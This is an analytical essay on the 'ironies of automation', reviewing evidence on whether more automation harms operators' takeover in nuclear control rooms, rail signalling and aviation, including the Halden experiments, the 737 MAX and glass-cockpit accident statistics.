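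Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that had varied the degree of automation. Each had measured routine performance, as well as performance after an unexpected failure, situation awareness before it, or both. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, though the fall in workload was less clear. Performance after failures and situation awareness got worse. The harm seemed most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

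Onnasch and colleagues used a coarse method. They ranked the degrees of automation in each experiment, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. Two results received different ranks only if the difference was statistically significant, so a tiny but significant difference could score 1, while a large difference in a small experiment could score 0. The analysis establishes the direction of the effect across many experiments, but it gives little indication of how many seconds or errors a further degree of automation adds.

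A bigger limitation is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, pointed this out in 2018 in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. None of those four experiments found a significant loss of awareness or of performance after a failure, though not all of them measured both. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the lumberjack effect might predict how students perform after a few hours of training, but they saw little evidence that it held for professionals in complex work.

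Endsley replied that these experiments were too small to detect much. Cummings and Mitchell had three participants for each degree of automation and still found a tendency towards worse performance with the most automation (p = 0.07). Calhoun and colleagues had six participants and found a weaker tendency in the same direction (p = 0.16). Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 air traffic controllers, who did better with a reliable aid than without one and tended to do worse with an unreliable one (p = 0.14). Three weak tendencies in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them, but Endsley chose these comparisons after seeing the results. They leave the question open, so the lumberjack effect has weaker support than the meta-analysis alone would suggest.

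### Sixteen valves and a stuck one

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect by reanalysing a 2002 experiment on computerised procedures. Researchers at Halden in Norway had run the experiment in a full-scope simulator with eight crews of three licensed nuclear operators, the kind of participants the meta-analysis lacked. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, from manual procedures to a system that carried out steps by itself.

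The crews began with a periodic test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the reactor. Over about half an hour, they opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the corresponding relief valves closed again. One relief valve did not close, so the plant did not reach the state required for the next step and the automated procedure could not continue. The correct response was to shut the block valve, a second valve in the same line. A further fault, such as a leak or an electrical failure, then triggered the relief system. Later the reactor shut down automatically and the relief system operated again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to limit the loss of coolant. The researchers prepared four versions of this scenario, with different valves and different later faults, and randomly assigned them to the four degrees of automation.

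The researchers measured situation awareness by asking operators after each scenario to rate, from one to six, how important eight plant readings had been. They then marked each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with those of process experts.

| Measure | Prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time after the valve failure | Slower | No significant effect |
| Task performance after the valve failure | Worse | No significant effect |
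| Workload | Lower | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better |
| Operators' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop difficulties | More difficulty, as Wickens and colleagues read the model | More difficulty |

The rise in awareness directly contradicts the lumberjack effect, but it is less solid than it first appears. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, gave the overall comparison of the four degrees as F(3,63) = 2.68, only just significant at p = 0.05. A separate test for a steady rise from each degree to the next gave p = 0.01. They reported that automation explained 30 per cent of the variation, which fits the test for a steady rise. The overall comparison implies (3 × 2.68) ÷ (3 × 2.68 + 63), or about 11 per cent. By the same formula, automation explained 20 per cent of the variation in operators' ratings of their out-of-the-loop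 difficulties and 41 per cent in their ratings of how well they had cooperated with the system. Both ratings got worse with more automation, and these results were clearer than the rise in awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning also based their scepticism on other Halden studies. In a 2002 experiment on a simulator owned by the French electricity company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as the predicted trade-off implied, but had no effect on performance after failures, on awareness or on workload. Judging from the statistics, however, there were only six participants, who were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators and worked alone. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. The researchers screened the recordings for signs that an operator was out of the loop and found 17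 probable cases, against 127 with no such sign. After process experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. However, the study had no comparison at lower degrees of automation, so it could not show whether more automation had made any difference.

The most awkward result for both sides comes from a 1998 study in which process experts classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification by measuring how many automatic devices were active in each scenario, how long they ran and how often people took over from them. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any ranking of the scenarios. A real plant has hundreds of controllers, interlocks and protective devices, each automated to a different extent. "Degree of automation" may therefore have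 a clear meaning for a single aid, such as a procedure system, but not for the plant as a whole. If so, designers can use the lumberjack effect when working on a particular aid, but owners cannot use it to judge whether manual takeover is riskier in one plant than in another.

Practitioners have run into the same difficulty. The FAA's 2013 review found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed scale of automation levels and then dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes.

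### Rail signallers and a closed platform

Train signalling offers a cleaner comparison, because British signallers already work at several degrees of automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers on the training simulator of a large London signal box, where all six had at least five years' experience. In the manual condition, the signaller set the route for every train. In the middle condition, trains followed fixed paths unless the signaller changed them. In the most automated condition, a program called Automatic Route Setting read the timetable, set the routes and decided which train should go first when two conflicted.

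Each signaller worked for half an hour in each condition. After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it. Every two minutes the signallers rated their workload from one to nine.

| Condition | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Timetable score for the half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
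| Fixed paths | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| Automatic Route Setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Workload was lowest with the most automation, even after the platform closed. The researchers had predicted that workload would fall as automation increased, but their earlier interviews with signallers had suggested that automation did not reduce it during disruption. Timetable scores were also highest with the most automation, although the difference between the top two conditions was not significant. The results count against the idea that automation necessarily becomes a burden in abnormal conditions.

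Workload did rise most steeply with the most automation, more than doubling. These signallers had often sat back and watched before the closure, then suddenly had to get involved. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the jump reflects the effort of catching up with the situation, as one would expect from Bainbridge's account of takeover. But the signallers started from so low a level that they still ended up with less to do than anyone else.

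The experiment was a mild test of takeover. The researcher announced the problem, so nobody had to detect it. The automation kept running, although it could not be relied on to make good decisions around a closed platform. Balfe and colleagues avoided disruptions that would require a lot of communication, which might have obscured the effect of automation, or the use of safety rules, which a signaller might have misapplied. They did not measure situation awareness because they had no suitable way to do so in signalling. The simulator also produced one timetable score for the whole half-hour, so the good results in the automated condition may be largely due to the quiet first half. The study is good evidence that automation can reduce workload during a disruption, but weak evidence about how well people rescue a system that has failed.

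### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the Halden experiment as the kind of research the field needed but denied that it had tested the lumberjack effect. Endsley made further criticisms in 2024, and Jamieson and Skraaning replied to both.

Wickens and colleagues' first objection was that the experiment involved the wrong kind of failure. A relief valve stuck, but the procedure system kept working and gave no wrong advice. More help from a working system might well improve how a crew handles a broken valve, so they thought a proper test required the aid itself to break down or mislead its users. Endsley otherwise sided with them, but she thought the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures. It also fits takeover in Bainbridge's sense, since the automatic procedure had stopped and the crew had to carry on without it. The experiment is therefore relevant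 to Bainbridge even if Wickens and colleagues are right that it does not test the narrower version of their own claim.

The measure of awareness is harder to defend. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that operators may know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. Endsley added that a questionnaire at the end of a scenario records what people have worked out by then, which may be much more than they knew when the trouble began. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve had troubled the crews throughout, so operators did not have to recall one isolated moment, and that stopping the simulator to ask questions would have disturbed the work. They are right about the interruptions, but their measure leaves out the current state of the plant, which is the part of situation awareness a person needs most at takeover. The result should not count as evidence that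 automation either improved or reduced the crews' awareness.

Endsley was wrong to treat the overlapping margins of error for the four degrees of automation as a reason to doubt the rise in awareness. When the same people work in every condition, those margins include lasting differences between people, which comparing each person's scores across conditions would remove. The margins can therefore overlap widely even if nearly everyone's score rises.

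Her point about the number of crews was stronger. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two degrees of automation has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its spread from crew to crew. Most effects in psychology are much smaller. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that their original test was somewhat weak for response time and performance. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which by their calculation raised the chance of detecting an effect to 94 per cent, and still found no significant effect (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for performance). That percentage assumes an effect of a particular size, so the larger analysis makes a big loss of performance unlikely in these scenarios but leaves room for a small one.

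Endsley also doubted that the crews were surprised, because every scenario involved a relief valve that stuck open and they would have been expecting it after the first one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order and that the crews did not simply learn the answer. Some never discovered the block valve, and others used it in one scenario but were slow to use it in the next. This shows that the problem stayed difficult, but randomising the order only spreads the effect of experience evenly across the degrees of automation. A fourth stuck valve would still be less unexpected than the first. The psychologist Shayne Loft noted in the same debate that people often detect an automatic system's first failure poorly and later ones better, and that most experiments, including the laboratory ones behind the lumberjack effect, present several failures in a session. This weakness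 affects both sides, and it matters a great deal because a real takeover usually follows a long period in which nothing went wrong.

Endsley also suggested that the crews had no competing tasks to draw their attention away. This is a reasonable concern, since research on complacency shows that people neglect automation mainly when they are busy with something else. Jamieson and Skraaning called the claim "grossly incorrect", saying their crews had to watch the rest of the plant and deal with problems that built up at the same time. The description of the scenarios supports them.

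Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed a reliable result in the operators' own ratings because it did not suit their argument. Loft agreed that experts' views deserved weight, because experts know how close they are to being overloaded, even if they keep their performance up. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators may have disliked the system because it was unfamiliar. Both readings are possible. A crew that reports more difficulty but performs equally well may be working harder to compensate, in which case the harm from automation would appear only in a more demanding emergency. However, the workload ratings did not change with the degree of automation, which gives this explanation little support.

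Finally, Wickens and colleagues noted that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation helped the crews in normal work or test the trade-off as a whole. This is correct, but the experiment did test takeover, the half of the trade-off that matters most to a designer worried about it.

These points stem from a disagreement about how to interpret the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, which a few good experiments with professionals could refute. Endsley says that it only makes trouble more likely, and that its size depends on competing tasks, training, the display and many other factors. Her version is more believable but much harder to test, because a defender can explain almost any null result by pointing to one of these factors. It would become useful to designers if its supporters said beforehand which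 control rooms should show the effect and which should not.

Endsley also classified the 26 airline accidents she had cited in 2023 and found that 58 per cent involved pilots who were out of the loop or had poor awareness. This shows that the problem occurs among experienced professionals, which Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment could not rule out. But the list has the same limitation as Strauch's choice of accidents and does not compare cockpits with more and less automation, so it cannot show that takeover gets worse as the degree of automation rises.

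### What counts as a failure of automation

The argument about the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to the broader question of what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they complained that researchers had not settled on a definition. A narrow definition covers only breakdowns of the aid itself, which leaves out many real accidents. A broad one, which Wickens had also used, covers any behaviour that the operator does not expect, including ordinary misunderstandings. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification instead, which they later revised.

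| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation stops working | An automatic system loses power |
| Systemic failure | The automation follows its program, but on false information or outside the conditions its designers foresaw | A faulty altimeter makes an autothrottle cut the engine power |
| Interaction breakdown | Operators cannot see or understand what the automation is doing | The automation enters a hidden mode |
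| Human and organisational slips | People misuse or misunderstand the automation for other reasons | A company gives its operators too little training |

In the altimeter case, a Boeing 737 crashed at Amsterdam in 2009. Strauch described its autothrottle as malfunctioning, but it was following its program. One altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the autothrottle reduced power as it would for a landing. An engineer could say that the automation never failed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, reject that defence because operators care about what the automation does for them and see any loss of its support as a failure.

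Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a failure arises from simple rules. The software pushed the nose down if three conditions held: a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It moved the aircraft's trim for 8.5 seconds and repeated this as long as the conditions lasted. On both fatal flights the sensor was wrong from the start, while the aircraft took off, accelerated and climbed normally. A person who could see the sensor's signal and knew what the software was for would have concluded that the sensor was broken, but the pilots' instruments did not show the signal. Boeing's designers had expected pilots to treat a software failure as an ordinary trim fault. But the bad sensor also set off other alarms, and the pilots were busy diagnosing those when the nose went down.

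A systemic failure of this kind makes takeover harder than a simple breakdown does. When an autopilot disconnects, the crew at least know that they must fly, but when automation acts on false information as if it were true, they must first realise that something is wrong and then find out why, perhaps while counteracting its actions. Experiments in which an aid suddenly stops may therefore underestimate the difficulty of takeover, whatever they show about the degree of automation.

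The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* invited responses to the article and printed fifteen commentaries in 2024. Several added cases, while others thought the classification addressed the wrong question. Mumaw wanted researchers to concentrate on how well the interface shows a crew what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warned that terms such as "automation failure" and "human performance challenges" lead people to blame engineers or operators rather than the organisations above them. She suggested labels that can overlap, so that those responsible for training and for design would have to meet about the same accident.

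Endsley's objection bears most directly on the dispute about takeover. She saw no evidence that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure, and without such evidence the categories would not matter for an experiment. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, describes one result that suggests people do respond differently. Demir and colleagues had teams of three operate a simulated drone and photograph targets. One member was a researcher playing an artificial teammate. When a display failed, the other two passed each other the missing information and carried on. When the supposed machine failed to understand them, they repeated their requests, and in many cases gave up and moved on to the next target without a photograph. Some assumed that they were at fault, because they thought the machine ought to know the task better than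 they did. The result shows that the kind of failure can change how people respond, although the comparison does not exactly match the categories in the table.

Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failure events from published experiments on automated driving into the classification to see how varied they were. They placed 82 among interaction breakdowns in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies had used a systemic failure. These results partly contradicted Skraaning and Jamieson, who had thought that experimenters nearly always used a sudden, unexplained loss of function. But they confirmed the pair's wider complaint that experiments cover few of the ways in which automation fails in practice.

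In their reply to the fifteen commentaries, Jamieson and Skraaning noted that nobody had defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic, a silence they called "conspicuous". They have a stake in the dispute, but Loft had volunteered the same criticism of his own work. His participants typically met a fixed number of failures at random moments, whereas professionals learn the conditions in which a system tends to fail and watch it more closely then. If that is common, laboratory experiments may exaggerate the lumberjack effect for familiar failures, though not for failures that nobody has seen before.

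### Newer simulator studies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to judge new control rooms largely on evidence from aviation, defence and other fields, so it set up its own simulator programme. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) compared two intermediate levels of automation in simulated emergency procedures. The computer acted only after the operator agreed at one level, and unless the operator objected at the other.

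The more automated version did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios people felt more hurried with it, particularly during simpler tasks, perhaps because the computer set the pace. They responded faster in some tasks but not in others. These results, like those of the Halden experiment, contradict the idea that more automation reliably makes routine work easier. However, the studies compared only two adjacent degrees of automation, so they provide little evidence about the difference between manual control and full automation.

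Other recent results are mixed. In a Chinese experiment on nuclear emergency procedures published in 2021, a high degree of automation gave good performance and a lower mental workload but reduced situation awareness, much as the lumberjack effect predicts. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested whether it helps to show operators what the automation is doing. It helped with automation that controlled individual components, but they could not repeat the result with automation that carried out procedures, which takes over most of an operator's thinking. Norman's remedy of better feedback may therefore work least well in the most automated control rooms.

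Reactor builders are moving ahead while the dispute remains unresolved. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation in the advanced reactors approaching deployment. A company that wants fewer operators per reactor has to know whether those who remain could take over from the automation.

### An experiment that could decide it

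So far, each side has evidence for a narrower claim than it wants to make. The laboratory experiments show that more automation can harm takeover among people with little training. The Halden experiment makes a large effect unlikely among licensed crews who have some reason to expect a fault. None of these experiments shows what happens when a system fails for the first time after a professional crew has trusted it for months.

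Researchers could test this by giving licensed crews one of two versions of the same procedure system, with equally good displays. One version would check the plant and show the next step, and the other would choose the step and carry it out. The two versions would fall on either side of the point at which the 2014 meta-analysis found that harm became likely. Crews would use their version in ordinary simulator training for several months while the researchers recorded their speed and errors in routine work.

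Each crew would then face one failure without warning. For a third of the crews, the procedure system would call for a wrong step, which would satisfy Wickens and colleagues. For another third, the system would rely on a false sensor reading, as happened on the 737 MAX. For the rest, a valve would stick and the procedure would halt, as at Halden. The researchers would time how long each crew took to notice the problem and to make the plant safe. For some crews, they would also freeze the simulator just before the failure and ask about the plant's current state. They would compare these crews separately in case the pause had alerted them.

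The experiment needs many crews because each can be surprised only once. The researchers would need about 64 crews for each version, or 128 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference half as large as the normal spread between crews. They would need 26 for each version to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 times the spread. No single laboratory could recruit so many, but licensed crews already train regularly on simulators, and the NRC keeps a database of how they perform there. Several operating companies could add the same failure to their normal training and pool the results.

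Both sides would first have to agree on how long a delay must be to matter for safety. If crews with the more automatic version did better in routine work but were slower by more than that after every kind of failure, the lumberjack effect would hold in the control room. If they were slower only when the procedure system itself gave bad advice, Wickens and colleagues would be right about why the Halden experiment found no effect. If the results ruled out a delay that long after any of the three failures, designers could stop treating the degree of automation as a danger in itself and concentrate on alarms, displays and training.

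## Whether falling accident rates show the ironies were solved

An engineer could cite the accident record as a reason to doubt that the ironies still matter. Companies have automated airliners, refineries and power stations far more heavily since 1983, and serious accidents in all three have become rarer. If automation left people unskilled, inattentive and unprepared to take over, more automation should have led to more disasters. Even Strauch, who argued in 2017 that the ironies remained unresolved, accepted that accidents had become less frequent and thought the fall was probably not luck. He recalled that two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States around 1983.

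### How far the rates have fallen

Strauch gave no figures for refineries or nuclear plants. The fullest records are for airliners, compiled by the two largest manufacturers. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a rate of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights for 2025, compared with 0.39 for 2005. A single year's rate can rest on three or four accidents, so longer periods are a better guide. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal accident rate was 60 per cent lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous ten years, while the number of flights rose by 22 per cent. Researchers funded by the FAA and Transport Canada also found a marked fall in the total accident rate between 1968 and 2007, whether measured per flight, per passenger or per passenger-mile.

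Airbus divides jets into four generations by their cockpit technology.

| Generation | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| Second, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| Third, from 1980 | Glass cockpits and flight management systems | 0.14 | 2025 |
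| Fourth, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer can refuse commands that would make the aircraft stall or roll too far | 0.04 | 2025 |

The rates for the first two generations come from earlier decades, when airports, training and air traffic control were different too. Only the third and fourth generations flew in the same years, and they differ in more than their cockpits. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation aircraft, two of which were cargo jets more than 30 years old. Age and maintenance may explain part of the gap.

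Airbus also has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Both manufacturers left out the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 after take-off in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. The 787 is a fourth-generation aircraft, and including the crash would raise the overall rate Airbus calculated for 2025 from 0.09 to 0.11. This would not change the long-term trend.

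According to Boeing, the earliest 737s, which had conventional cockpits, had 0.87 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures. The rate fell to 0.27 for the next series and 0.08 for the one after that, then rose back to 0.27 for the 737 MAX. The MAX had only two such crashes, too few to establish that it is less safe than its predecessor, but in both the crew was trying to counteract software that earlier 737s did not have.

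Strauch's statement about recent American accidents now needs updating. He wrote that the latest fatal jet accident in the United States was the Boeing 777 crash at San Francisco in 2013, and that the previous fatal accident, in 2009, involved a turboprop. In 2018 debris from a failed engine killed a passenger on a Southwest Airlines 737. In 2019 an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas after its crew accidentally triggered the mode for abandoning a landing and the first officer pushed the nose down. Boeing's list for 2025 adds two more. On 29 January a regional jet approaching Arlington, Virginia, collided with an army helicopter, killing 67 people. On 4 November a UPS cargo jet lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and 14 people died. Of these four, only the Texas crash mainly involved how a crew handled the automation.

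### Why the trend alone decides little

Other things changed besides automation. Strauch attributes the fall in accidents to more reliable hardware and software, better operating procedures, stricter oversight and improved training, among other factors. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture alongside its technology. Airlines also learned to search routine flight recordings for dangerous habits, such as descending too fast towards a particular airport. These changes overlapped, so nobody can tell from the overall accident rate how much each contributed.

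Some of the most successful new equipment also reverses the arrangement that Bainbridge criticised, because the machine monitors the person. A terrain warning system tracks the flight path and sounds an alert if the aircraft is heading for a mountain. A collision avoidance system warns of other aircraft and shows the pilot which way to go. Bainbridge had recommended designs in which the computer catches errors while the person keeps control, so the lives these systems saved are not evidence against her argument.

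Fly-by-wire protection is a harder case for her supporters. Airbus counted no fatal accidents from loss of control in flight among fourth-generation aircraft in the past ten years. When the computer prevents a loss of control, pilots have no recovery to mishandle, so more automation can prevent some of the accidents that Bainbridge feared. However, the Airbus A330 of Air France flight 447 belonged to the same generation, and it lost its stall protection at the same time as its autopilot. The ten-year figure excludes that accident only because it happened in 2009.

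The mix of accidents can also change as the total falls. Over the past 20 years, the rate at which crews flew aircraft into the ground without losing control fell by 94 per cent, while the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control fell by 72 per cent. Both kinds became much rarer, but the ratio of loss-of-control accidents to the other kind rose to between four and five times its earlier level. Loss of control is the category closest to a failed takeover, although many such accidents begin without any fault in the automation.

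Overall safety can diverge widely from how well operators take over from automation. Suppose an airline industry automates its fleet and total accidents fall by four fifths.

| Invented figures for 10 million flights | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 100 | 20 |
| Accidents at takeover | 20 | 12 |
| Share of accidents at takeover | 20% | 60% |
| Times a crew had to take over | 20,000 | 4,000 |
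| Accidents per 1,000 takeovers | 1 | 3 |

Passengers in this example are five times safer, but a crew that has to take over is three times as likely to crash. Accidents at takeover have still become less common, because the automation fails so rarely. The crews' decline can't be seen from the accident figures alone. If crews had taken over 24,000 times after automation instead of 4,000, the same 12 accidents would mean that they had become twice as good at it.

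### Light aircraft with two kinds of cockpit

A rising accident rate can also mislead, as private flying in the United States shows. The NTSB reported in the early 2010s that the fatal accident rate for personal flights had risen by 25 per cent in ten years. During roughly the same period, glass cockpits almost completely replaced dials in new light aircraft. Neither this overlap nor the airlines' record proves whether the new cockpits are safe or dangerous. A better test would compare similar aircraft with different cockpits over the same years.

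The NTSB attempted such a comparison in 2010, expecting to find that glass cockpits had made light aircraft safer. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) summarises the study, which covered 8,364 single-engine aircraft built between 2002 and 2006 and their accidents from 2002 to 2008.

| Measure | Conventional cockpit | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,848 | 5,516 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 141 | 125 |
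| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 23 (16% of accidents) | 39 (31% of accidents) |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

The total accident rates for 2006 and 2007 were almost the same for glass cockpit and conventional aircraft, at between 3.7 and 3.8 per 100,000 hours. The fatal rates look very different, but they are based on few accidents and on survey estimates of hours flown. *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* compares them with the 2007 fatal rate for the whole US light aircraft fleet, which was 1.18. The fatal rate for glass cockpit aircraft was therefore close to average, while the rate for conventional aircraft was unusually low.

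How people used the aircraft probably explains some of this. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), flying schools used the conventional aircraft more, and these aircraft flew more hours a year on shorter trips. Conventional aircraft had more accidents during take-off and landing, when low speeds make a crash easier to survive. Owners of glass cockpit aircraft took longer trips and spent more time flying on instruments in cloud, where accidents are more often fatal. Pilots of glass cockpit aircraft had more of these accidents even though, as a group, they were better qualified and more experienced.

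The pilots' association AOPA, in *NTSB report on glass cockpits leaves unanswered questions*, objected that the study had not taken these different missions into account. This objection is only partly fair, because the NTSB also looked at personal and business flights separately, and glass cockpit aircraft still had the higher fatal accident rate.

The NTSB concluded that glass cockpits had not yet brought the expected improvement in safety. It blamed a lack of preparation rather than the screens, and asked the FAA to require training on the equipment each pilot would use. In one of its cases, a blocked pitot probe caused the pilot to lose the airspeed, altitude and rate-of-climb readings. In a conventional cockpit, only the airspeed dial would have failed. The display showed that a computer had failed, but not why or whether the pilot could fix it in flight.

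A larger study soon cast doubt on the higher fatal rate. *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, written by the statistician David Jack Kenny for AOPA's Air Safety Institute in 2012, examined more than 20,000 light aircraft. Kenny argued that the NTSB had overlooked a change in the fleet. Cirrus and Columbia began selling fast new designs just as glass cockpits arrived, and these aircraft had a high fatal accident rate with either kind of cockpit. Kenny had no flight hours for individual models, so he counted accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years, where an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year. The rates below are calculated from his counts.

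| Aircraft | Fatal rate, conventional | Fatal rate, glass | Take-off and landing accidents, conventional | Take-off and landing accidents, glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered Cessnas and Pipers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| More powerful older designs | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Cirrus and Columbia | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| All three groups | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

Glass cockpit aircraft had a lower fatal accident rate in every group but a higher one overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because Cirrus and Columbia aircraft accounted for about half of the time in service with glass cockpits but less than 4 per cent of the time with dials. The same mix of aircraft may partly explain the NTSB's result. But Kenny's differences within each group are small, and some rest on only a handful of fatal accidents. AOPA later added a note to *Report compares glass, analog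 panel safety* saying that it had removed the study from its website, but gave no reason.

Accidents during take-offs, landings and abandoned landings were more common with glass cockpits in all three groups. Kenny could not explain this, but suggested that pilots might find dials easier to read when speed and height are changing quickly, or might be looking at the screens instead of out of the window. Light aircraft pilots normally fly these phases by hand, so lost manual skill is another possible explanation, but nobody recorded how much these pilots had relied on their autopilots.

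Neither study really tests Bainbridge's argument, because both compared aircraft by their displays rather than by how much of the flying the automation did, and neither counted how often a pilot had to take over. They are more useful as a warning about comparing accident rates, since even with thousands of similar aircraft, the result depended on how people used the aircraft and which models the researchers grouped together.

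### Counting takeovers as well as accidents

Bainbridge predicted that the people left in charge of automated systems would be badly prepared when the computer could not cope. People often attribute a different claim to her, that automated systems would have more accidents than manual ones, and a better safety record is evidence against only that claim.

The accident record does limit how much harm the ironies can be doing in airliners. By Airbus' count, there was about one fatal accident of any kind for every 11 million flights in 2025, so failed takeovers cannot have caused more than that. Anyone who cites Bainbridge as a reason to remove automation from airliners would have to show that removing it would not bring back the errors it now prevents. Her argument is a stronger reason to prepare crews better for the automation they have.

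To test her prediction, researchers would need counts of successful takeovers, which published accident lists do not include. Boeing's list for 2025 has 36 accidents, and only one of the descriptions mentions an autopilot disconnecting. That accident happened on a United Airlines 787 near Abidjan in January, when the aircraft's altitude swung up and down and one person was seriously injured. If everyone had been wearing a seat belt, the event would probably not have appeared on the list.

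Accident categories do not identify takeovers either. The two 737 MAX crashes began the same way, but the classification Boeing uses puts the Indonesian crash under loss of control and the Ethiopian one under component failure.

Voluntary reports include some events that cause no damage. According to General Aviation News (2026), the share of reports to NASA's safety database that concerned automation rose from 8.6 per cent in 2015 to 11.2 per cent in 2024. But pilots choose what to report, and they would report more trouble with automation simply because they used it more.

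Flight recorders are a more promising source, since airlines already collect their data from ordinary flights. Boeing says it is investing more in studying flights with safe outcomes. Researchers could find every unexpected autopilot or autothrottle disconnection, including those that ended without incident. They could measure how far the aircraft strayed from its intended speed, height and path, and how long the crew took to steady it. They would also need to know how long the automation had been in control and how recently the pilot had flown by hand. Control room operators could collect similar records whenever an automatic system stopped and they had to take over.

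Bainbridge's prediction would gain support if operators handled takeovers worse after long periods of monitoring or with little recent practice, once researchers had accounted for the difficulty of the fault. If neither made a difference, her account of takeover would be wrong in that setting, even if the accident rate had risen.
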